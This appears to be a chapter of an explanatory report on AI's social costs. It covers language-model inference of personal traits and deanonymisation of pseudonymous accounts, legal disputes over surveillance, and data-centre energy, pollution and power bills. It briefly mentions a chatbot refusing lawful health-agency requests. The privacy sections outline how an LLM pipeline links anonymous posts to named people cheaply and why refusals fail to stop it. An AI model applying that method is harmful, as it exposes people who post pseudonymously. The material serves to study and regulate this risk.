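Privacy researchers measure identifying information in *bits*. Each bit halves the number of people someone could be. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits are enough to single out one person among the 8 billion on Earth. A fact true of a fraction *p* of the population supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits, and the bits from independent facts add up.

About 20 bits of information are enough to identify one person in a city of a million. Someone's sex (shared with half the city) supplies 1 bit, their birth year (1 in 80) supplies 6.3, and their occupation (1 in 500) supplies 9. Together, these 16.3 bits narrow the search to 1,000,000 / (2 × 80 × 500), or about 12 people. A remark about a bus route or an unusual breed of dog could be enough to identify which of the 12 is the right person.

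This sum assumes that the traits are independent, but real traits rarely are. Suppose the occupation is midwife, and the city has 2,000 midwives, 99% of them women, spread evenly over 40 birth years. Once we know the job, learning that the person is a woman narrows the search very little, and about 50 female midwives share each birth year instead of 12. But there are only 20 male midwives, or one for every two birth years, so a man's sex, birth year and job would probably identify him. Links between traits therefore make typical people harder to identify and unusual people easier. The correct calculation multiplies the share of people who are of that sex, the share of people of that sex who were born that year, and the share of people of that sex and birth year who do the job.

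The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex is unique for 87% of Americans. Sex and a full birth date allow about 2 × 365 × 80 = 58,400 combinations, so in a ZIP code with 10,000 residents most people will have a combination that no one else there has. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and a study of mobile phone records in which four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of people.

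To identify a person from a unique row in a table, somebody still has to connect the row to a name, usually with a second source such as a voter register. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov did this by matching supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public reviews on the film site IMDb. Their method needed data in neat columns, but most of what people reveal online is in ordinary sentences. Connecting those sentences to a name used to take a skilled investigator hours, so it was worth doing only for an important target.

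### Inferring private facts from posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test of whether language models could read text for clues about its writer, as an investigator would. In one example, a commenter complained about always getting stuck at a nasty intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

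Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. The comments dated from 2012 to early 2016 and came from forums where people were likely to mention personal details. The researchers read the comments themselves and recorded what they could about each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income, which took about 112 hours of work. They then gave the comments to nine models and compared the models' answers with the 1,066 labels they felt reasonably certain about.

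GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), which had only 40 labels. It reached 86.2% on location, even though it had to name the place without a list of options. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models did the work 240 times as fast as human readers and at a hundredth of the cost.

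The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with labels that the researchers had inferred themselves, using search engines and forum names that the models did not see. The researchers did not check the labels with the Reddit users, and they included an attribute only if a human reader could infer it. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could infer personal attributes nearly as well as a careful person when the posts contained enough clues. It provides little evidence of how many facts a model could infer about a randomly chosen Reddit user.

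Removing the obvious clues gave only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that deletes details such as place names, ages and organisations. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, even though the tool was meant to delete every mention of a location. Across all the attributes that the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, because the hardest labels depended on slang and context that the tool left in place.

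The researchers also simulated a chatbot that makes friendly conversation while trying to learn a user's age, sex and place of residence. Its guesses were right 59.2% of the time over 224 conversations, though the simulated users were told not to reveal these facts. Since GPT-4 played both parts, this is weak evidence about how real people would respond.

### Matching anonymous accounts to names

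Knowing that someone is a 45-year-old nurse in Melbourne is not enough to identify her. Lermen and colleagues tested the remaining step, *deanonymisation*, which means connecting an anonymous or pseudonymous profile to a real person or to another of that person's accounts. A model summarises each person's writing, software finds similar summaries in a second collection, and a more capable model judges whether any of the closest candidates is the same person. The system gives no answer when its confidence is too low.

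Such a system is hard to test ethically because researchers can check an answer only if they already know who the person is. Lermen and colleagues began with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified between 25% and 52%. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, so a million would cost between $1 million and $4 million at the same price, which many governments and large companies could afford.

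The agent also searched for people who really had expected anonymity. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had released partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on the interviews of the 33 who had talked about their past research. They judged that it identified nine correctly, misidentified two and did not name the other 22. They describe this as 50% more matches than an earlier attempt, which had found six, but that attempt covered only 24 scientists, so the rates are almost the same (27% and 25%).

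The researchers then built larger tests, in which every person they searched for had a true match among the candidates. The table gives the share of people found when the system answered only above a confidence threshold, set so that 99% of its answers were correct. The older method adapts the Netflix attack.

| Test | People sought | Candidates | Found by older method | Found with language models |
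|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| One Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| One Reddit user's posts before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | about 0% | about a third |

The film test was difficult because the system first reduced each user's posts to a set of film reviews, and almost half the users had mentioned only one film in both places. People who write more are much easier to find. When the required precision was 90%, the system found 3.1% of users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

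Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate success against people who are trying to hide. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn probably wasn't being careful about what else they posted, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one. The models may also have seen some of the posts during training, but extra reasoning improved the results, which suggests that memorization doesn't fully explain them.

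A further complication is that a real search often has no right answer, because the person sought isn't among the candidates. This is the base-rate problem behind Chouldechova's equation, with *precision* as another name for the positive predictive value. Let π be the share of searches that have a true match. Among these, the system names the right person in a share *T* and a wrong person in a share *W*. Where there is no true match, it names somebody anyway in a share *F*. Then

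precision = π*T* / [π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*].

Suppose *T* is 50%, and *W* and *F* are both 1%. If every search has a true match, precision is 98%, meaning that 98% of the people named are the right ones. If only one search in 100 has a true match, precision drops to a third. An employer would face this problem if it searched its staff for a whistleblower who doesn't work there.

An attacker can respond by accepting only matches in which the system is more confident. Lermen and colleagues report that one version of their system could still find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision when only one search in 10,000 had a true match. Their sample was too small to establish this. At that base rate, 90% precision allows only about one false match per million searches that have no true match, and they tested 5,000 such searches. Even if none of the 5,000 produced a false match, the actual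 rate of false matches could still be 6 in 10,000, in which case about 98% of the system's identifications would be wrong. They rightly present the general claim as a conjecture.

The results are much firmer for people who do have a match in a known group, and they mainly concern the cost of identifying someone. Both Staab's and Lermen's teams point out that the models use the same clues a good investigator would. A stalker who pays for such a search is misusing the model under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test, since his victim would be safe if he had behaved better. But one stalker's restraint would not change the price of a search. Anyone who posts under a pseudonym about an illness or an abusive boss now has to consider that many people could afford to find out who they are, and some will decide not to post.

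### Why one person's consent is not enough

Privacy law often relies on consent, which works best when the facts people disclose are only about themselves. But what other people write can also expose someone. The commenter who mentioned a hook turn never named Melbourne, and GPT-4 could infer the city only because others had written about how people drive there. Friends and colleagues can reveal more specific facts by posting a photograph of a party or mentioning someone's new job. Disclosure therefore creates an externality, an effect on people who didn't agree to it. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), a paper on infrastructure for data markets, calls privacy harm the most widely accepted externality in those markets.

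When one user shares data, the platform also learns about similar users. The economics article *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains how this lowers the price of data. Those similar users have less left to protect, so they accept less money for their own data. The market ends up with more sharing, at lower prices, than people's concern for privacy would justify.

In a made-up example, Ana and Ben are alike enough that either one's data reveals 70% of what there is to know about the other. If a platform knew everything about one of them, it would gain $8 and that person would lose $10 worth of privacy. Since the loss is bigger than the gain, the data ought to stay private.

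- If Ana expects Ben to sell, she expects to lose $7 of her privacy whatever she does. Selling costs her only the remaining $3, so she will accept any offer above that.
- Ben makes the same calculation about Ana.
- The platform buys both sets of data for a little over $6 and gains $16. Ana and Ben lose $20 worth of privacy between them.

If each trusted the other to refuse, neither would sell for $3. But the platform could persuade Ben on his own by offering him slightly more than $10. His data would be worth $8 for what it revealed about him and $5.60 for what it revealed about Ana. Ana would lose $7 of privacy without being asked or paid.

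If Ana and Ben each valued their privacy at less than $8, selling would create more value than it destroyed, though they would still get a poor price. Some spillovers are also beneficial, as when one patient's records help doctors treat another. Still, the model explains why a low price for data is poor evidence that people don't care about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. They propose an intermediary that would alter people's data before sharing it, so that it reveals less about those who chose not to sell.

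### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought in court over the use of language models on Americans' data. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

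In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that can shut a company out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

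Both sides said they opposed illegal surveillance. The radio station WFMD reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". The difficulty with a clause forbidding mass surveillance was that some surveillance is legal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing. In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, the Bloomberg reporters Bang and Gallagher describe such purchases as lightly regulated. US agencies, including the Defense Department, have bought data from brokers who repackage information from advertising marketplaces.

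Such records may come without names, but four points in time and space can be enough to single out a phone's owner, and a language model could combine the records with what the owner has written online. Anthropic would presumably call doing this to millions of Americans mass surveillance, whereas an agency could say that each purchase was lawful. In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University thought it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Claude for this, given the restrictions in US law. Matthew Guariglia, who studies surveillance, focused instead on what the government could physically do, since uses tend to follow once the infrastructure exists.

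Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that no supplier could hold a veto over the department. The government's case did not depend on wanting to spy on anyone. Elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters for how they use the armed forces. The law also does not settle what counts as "mass surveillance", so a commander might have to guess whether a lawful operation would breach a contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that such uncertainty is an operational problem when a mission depends on the supplier. The government's one practical example was from 2025, when an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nothing in the court record suggested malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

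These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it do so. But the government went much further. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different statutes.

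In California the case went to Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing *Mobley v. Workday*. In March she temporarily blocked the measures, saying that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage, because it had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and kept negotiating for a contract afterwards.

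The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorised, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but held that the statute's application depends on what a supplier does, not on its motives.

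The two rulings are closer than their results suggest. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so the company cannot sabotage that copy. But Anthropic does train each new version, and the Washington majority was concerned with what a supplier might build in. That concern would apply to any company that trains a model to refuse anything. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported that Anthropic made a related argument on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case: the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor.

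On 18 November the government urged the court to deny a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. As of 20 November the court had announced no decision. The September ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products.

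Neither court was deciding whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, so one company's refusal may change only which model the Pentagon uses. If a contract allows any lawful use, only the law limits how the government can use the model.

### Limits on buying, inferring and matching

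In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that this does not apply when an agency buys similar records on the open market. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed much of this gap by requiring a court order for such purchases. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

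Opponents of such limits point out, correctly, that an advertiser or a foreign government could go on buying what the police could not. But constitutional rules bind the state more tightly because it can arrest people and an advertiser cannot. The bill's narrow scope is a more serious weakness, since it would not have stopped a stalker from searching for someone or an agency from reading public posts, which were all Lermen's team needed. Rules that let individuals delete their data, such as California's Delete Act, would not fully protect Ana. Even if she deleted every record a broker holds about her, Ben's records could still expose her.

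The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more of the problem because it regulates private companies as well as most public bodies. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and Staab and colleagues consider all eight attributes they tested to be personal data. Whether a person is "identifiable" depends partly on the cost and time that identification would take with available technology. If a search that once took an investigator hours now costs $4, data that a company could once treat as anonymous may come under the regulation, even though the data hasn't changed. The GDPR's strongest protection, which is for sensitive data, can also apply to inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could amount to processing sensitive data, because readers could infer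 the official's sexual orientation.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company in Europe needs a legal basis to infer someone's income or illness from their posts, and usually has to tell them. In practice, people rarely learn that a company has made an inference, so few can complain. The regulation also exempts purely personal activities and does not cover national security.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned manipulation that causes significant harm, social scoring, using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, and indiscriminately scraping facial images to build recognition databases. It also bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face, to infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. None of the bans mentions identifying someone from what they write. Inferring a man's religion from his face would break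 the Act, but inferring it from his forum posts would mainly be a matter for the GDPR. Lawmakers wrote the list with cameras in mind, and the experiments suggest that text deserves similar attention. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like Anthropic's in Europe.

Developers can train models to refuse requests that invade privacy, but in 2023 they had hardly begun. Meta's Llama 2 models refused none of the requests in Staab's experiment, and Google's PaLM 2 models refused the most, at 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments about topics such as domestic violence, so the subject, rather than the invasion of privacy, may have triggered the filter. Refusal rates may well be higher in newer models. But Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can solve the problem, because each step of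 their method looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. A model strict enough to refuse those tasks would be useless to most customers, and the health agency's trouble with Claude shows that mistaken refusals also hinder lawful users. Refusals can still deter a casual stalker who types a direct request.

Forums and social networks may have more control, since they hold the text. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast outsiders can collect posts, detecting automated copying and restricting bulk downloads. Each would make a search more expensive, which matters because the main change is how little a search now costs. But these measures would do little to protect what people have already written. Staab and colleagues got their Reddit comments from an archive that others had already copied, and some were more than ten years old.

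## Data centres: less energy per answer, more energy in total

A search that unmasks a forum user can cost a few dollars partly because a language model needs little electricity for each answer. The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments on energy. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But the *data centres* that house the models, large buildings full of computer servers, keep using more electricity in total. Their use grew by 17% in 2025 to 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), and the IEA expects it to reach about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

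AI accounts for only part of the 2025 total. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) attributes 155 TWh, about 0.5% of the world's electricity, to data centres that mainly run AI, whose consumption rose by 50% that year. Even figures for past years are uncertain. S&P Global's estimate for 2025 is higher, at about 788 TWh. It includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably explains almost two-thirds of the gap, but neither organisation publishes enough about its methods to explain all of the rest.

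### What one answer takes

Outsiders usually have to estimate the energy an answer uses from hardware specifications and guesses about how people use the model, but Google could measure it. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the energy used by the machines that served the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025 and divided it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt took 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), less than a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, and the processors and memory around them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for surges used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion used another 0.02 Wh. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. The study leaves out the training of the models, the internet connection and the user's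 own device.

"Median" has an unusual meaning here. Elsworth and colleagues calculated an average for each model, ranked the models, and reported the average of the one that served the middle prompt. This is a sensible way to describe a typical user, because a few energy-intensive prompts can distort a mean. But total consumption depends on the mean. In an invented example where 60% of prompts took 0.24 Wh and 40% took 5 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh, while the mean would be 2.14 Wh, about nine times as much.

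PC Gamer reported that Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, two researchers whose earlier estimates the Google paper cites, objected that it compared its median with their averages. The paper also left out images and video. Google estimated that each prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops, but counted only water used at its own sites. Ren complained that this omits the water power stations use to generate the electricity, Windows Central reported. According to Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*, Google had compared its on-site figure with his highest figure for total water.

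The critics also disputed Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams, because it gives the company credit for the clean energy it buys. According to Google's own paper, a kilowatt-hour in its data centres caused 94 grams of emissions in 2024 with that credit and 345 grams without it. At the higher rate, with Google's allowance for making the hardware unchanged, a median prompt comes to about 0.09 grams, three times the published figure but still very little. Masley makes a similar point about water in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*. He objects that a headline calling the five-drop estimate "misleading" leads readers to imagine a worrying amount without telling them what it is. Even the highest estimate that Google cites from Ren's work is about 50 millilitres, a fifth of a glass.

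The critics are right about the omissions, but simple questions do not account for most of the electricity data centres use. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. Heavier uses need far more energy per request. Our World in Data quotes an IEA estimate of about 50 Wh for a request to an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a task in many steps, when the agent also reasons at length. That is about 200 times the energy used by Google's median prompt, and it covers only the chips. Twenty such requests a day would equal about 6% of the average EU resident's share of electricity consumption.

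### How efficiency can raise the total

When a service needs less energy, it usually becomes cheaper, and people use more of it. Economists call this the *rebound effect*. Jevons described it in *The Coal Question*, where he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal.

Let ε be the energy per answer and *p* the price of an answer. Suppose people ask for *N* = *Ap*^(−*e*) answers, where *A* is the general level of demand and *e* is the *price elasticity*. An elasticity of 1.5 means that a 1% price cut brings about 1.5% more use. If the price is proportional to the energy, so that *p* = *k*ε, total energy is

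*E* = ε*N* = ε × *A*(*k*ε)^(−*e*) = *Ak*^(−*e*) × ε^(1−*e*).

With *e* = 1.5, halving the energy per answer leads people to ask for 2.83 times as many answers, so total consumption rises by 41% ((½)^(−0.5) ≈ 1.41). With *e* = 1, total consumption stays the same, and with *e* = 0.5 it falls by 29%.

In reality the price also has to cover chips, buildings and staff. If energy makes up a share *s* of the price and nothing else changes, halving the energy lowers the price only to 1 − *s*/2 times its original value. The elasticity in the table is still 1.5.

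| Energy's share of the price | New price | Number of answers | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | × 2.83 | +41% |
| 50% | 75% | × 1.54 | −23% |
| 10% | 95% | × 1.08 | −46% |

For small improvements in energy efficiency, total energy use rises only if *e* × *s* is greater than 1, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand and *s* is energy's share of the price. If energy makes up a tenth of the price, the elasticity would have to exceed 10, which would be extraordinarily high.

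This argument against the rebound effect assumes that costs other than energy stay the same. They do for a chip that uses half the power at the same speed and price. Better software often lowers them too, because each answer takes less machine time. Elsworth and colleagues found that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, mostly through improvements to the models. Emissions from making the hardware, which they allocated by machine time, fell 36-fold per prompt. If the hardware cost per answer fell by a similar factor, the price could have fallen by about as much as the energy use, as in the first row of the table.

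The recent totals are compatible with a strong rebound but do not prove one. If the energy per task fell tenfold in a year while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they did about 15 times as much work. An elasticity of only 1.18 would produce this if the price per task fell as fast as the energy per task and *A* stayed constant. But *A* surely grew, since the IEA reports that major model providers tripled their active users over the year. So some of the growth would have happened without efficiency gains, and these figures are not enough to work out how much.

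Efficiency may also save little energy for now because computing capacity is scarce. The IEA describes shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections. A company that cannot meet demand will use any capacity it frees to serve more customers rather than switch machines off.

### Gas turbines outside Memphis

Because grid connections are scarce, American developers who cannot wait for one are building gas-fired generators on site. The IEA expects such generators to supply between 15 and 27 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, mostly in the United States. Developers need to install 30% to 70% more capacity than a data centre uses for a reliable supply.

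xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was one developer that did not wait. Now owned by SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI, it runs the chatbot Grok from data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the capacity of the larger one, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts (MW). Running at full load all year, it would use 8.3 TWh, more than twice what the IEA estimates AI would need to answer all the world's internet searches.

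At the first site, Colossus 1, xAI ran up to 35 turbines that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said had no permits. Residents of Boxtown, a historically and mostly Black neighbourhood nearby, fought the pollution. The company later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. For Colossus 2, it put the power plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, so Mississippi decides on the plant's permits even though the data centre is in another state.

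In April 2026 the NAACP sued over the turbines at xAI's Colossus 2 data centre under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines in its complaint, with a combined capacity of 495 MW. It estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. By October its figures had risen to more than 5,000, 400 and 47 tons, probably in large part because the company had added turbines. There were 69 temporary turbines by November.

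These figures are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the plant has the potential to emit, not measurements of what it has emitted or what people in Southaven have breathed. What people breathe also depends on the wind and on how hard the turbines run. The estimates are good evidence that the plant could be a major source of pollution, but they cannot show how many people it has made ill.

xAI's best defence is that it asked the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality, which said in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permit because they would stay on flatbed trailers and were therefore "mobile". But the federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite view in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. xAI also argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that the Constitution does not allow private groups to enforce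 the Act. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, saying that the military depends on the company's AI and that the suit threatened national security.

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request to end the case, and on 30 October she rejected xAI's. She reasoned that generators this large, which nobody intends to move while they are running, are not mobile sources. She has not yet decided whether xAI is liable or ruled on the NAACP's request to shut the turbines down in the meantime. On 30 November, the government asked her for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

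The plant might remain even if the NAACP wins. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* reports that the company plans to retire the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 and is building a permanent 1.2 GW plant. It has had a permit for 41 turbines at the permanent plant since March 2026. The dispute is largely about the air people nearby breathe until the temporary turbines are retired, and whether a company can start operating before it gets its permits.

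State inspectors found in July that xAI had also begun building on about 30 acres without the water permits meant to keep construction runoff out of streams. According to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*, the fines can reach $25,000 a day, and the company told investors to expect a total of up to $6.1 million. That is 0.03% of the $20 billion it is spending on the data centre. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test, xAI bears much of the blame, because a more patient company could have spared its neighbours. But such a small fine gives a company in a hurry little reason to wait for permits.

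### Emissions, water and bills

The harm to the climate is global, and better known than the local harms. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now. A United Nations University estimate for 2025, which FeedBagel's *UN report* summarises, is similar, at 189 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If AI-focused centres use an average mix of electricity, their third of the total is around 60 million tonnes. The true figures could well be higher, because S&P's total for electricity use is between a fifth and a third above the IEA's, even after subtracting a plausible 150 to 200 TWh for cryptocurrency. Even so, the IEA expects data centres to cause only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035.

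AI might also save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented applications, such as tuning industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the energy the world's consumers use. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what data centres may use in 2030. But the estimate assumes that companies overcome obstacles such as missing data and a lack of digital skills. The IEA also calculates that if AI speeds up economic growth, world energy demand could be 1% to 4% higher in 2035, which could cancel the saving. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, consider all such effects deeply uncertain, so it would be rash to treat the savings as an offset yet, and they would not improve the air in Southaven in any case.

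AI's water use is hard to estimate more closely than to an order of magnitude. Google's data centres evaporate 1.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour their computers use. At that rate, 155 TWh of AI computing would take roughly 180 billion litres a year on site, but other companies cool their machines differently, and this figure leaves out the water used by power stations. A world total is also of limited use, because a litre matters far more in a town with a drought. Google says its new data centres in places short of water will normally use air cooling. That can use more electricity, which is why Google often cools with water.

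Electricity bills depend even more on location. Data centres use about 5% of electricity in the United States but more than a quarter in Virginia, and over 20% in Ireland. The IEA points out that a large, steady customer can raise or lower everyone else's price. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $4 billion a year and sells 40 TWh, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour towards those costs. A new data centre then buys 10 TWh.

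- If the grid has spare capacity and serving the newcomer costs $0.5 billion a year, the average falls to 9 cents.
- If the grid needs new power stations and lines costing $2 billion a year, it rises to 12 cents.
- If the utility builds all of this and the data centre then takes only half the electricity it asked for, the average is 13.3 cents.

The last case is a real danger, because data centres fill up gradually and their operators often request bigger connections than they need at first. A contract that made the data centre pay the $2 billion however much electricity it used would keep everyone else paying 10 cents.

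This risk is now in dispute in Louisiana, where the utility Entergy is already building three gas plants for Meta's $50 billion Hyperion data centre and wants approval for seven more. It applied under a 2025 directive that lets utilities skip a rule meant to make them look for the cheapest options. Three groups are suing the state's Public Service Commission over the directive. On 2 December they asked a judge to stop the commission from voting on the new plants, which it expects to do on 16 December, according to WWNO's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026). An expert witness for the groups says the directive exposes existing customers to unreasonable financial risk. The commission has maintained that the directive was not a rule change, for which the state's courts require public notice.

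### Rules, and the pause in Texas

Texas has tried to make data centres cover their own costs. Under Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, a large new customer must prove that it controls a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades it needs and accept being cut off in an emergency (Kern, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, 2026). It must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. Regulators are working on further rules. In one draft, a project that withdraws would pay the utility's costs and then get back only 20% of its remaining security deposit, with the rest used to benefit other customers (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). These rules address the third case above fairly directly.

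They also discourage speculative requests, of which Texas seems to have many. By August 2026, developers had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to connect 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The record demand on the whole Texas grid was 91 GW. If all those data centres ran continuously, they would use about 3,700 TWh a year, nearly four times what the IEA expects data centres worldwide to use in 2030. Thomas Gleeson, the chairman of the state's utility commission, has said that much of this demand will never materialise.

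On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to stop connecting data centres until they had audited every project in the queue. Developers had to disclose their finances, ownership, expected power and water use, and plans for dealing with noise and other nuisances, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). On 21 September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

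In the audit, ERCOT heard from 93% of 465 projects, whose connections depended on replying. When the commission had earlier asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, only 28 replied, Jacobs reported in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. The lists and the questions differed, but the contrast suggests that a duty to disclose works much better when companies face consequences for not answering.

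The pause did less to restrain building. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called it "all hat and no cattle" and wanted laws instead. In October the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that the environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits, which it then suspended. On 3 November Abbott lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a longer halt. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, the agency resumed normal permit reviews two weeks later because ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts, although ERCOT does not plan to report its full findings until 10 December. The first permit after reviews resumed seems to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre at its Starbase site.

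The August order also exempted data centres that generate their own power and stay off the grid. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect the grid and other people's bills, but it encourages developers to build the kind of plant that Southaven's residents are complaining about. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has promised to pause approvals until the legislature passes stricter laws. If those laws again cover only connections to the grid, developers will have another reason to install their own turbines.

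## Young workers' jobs and the division of income between work and ownership

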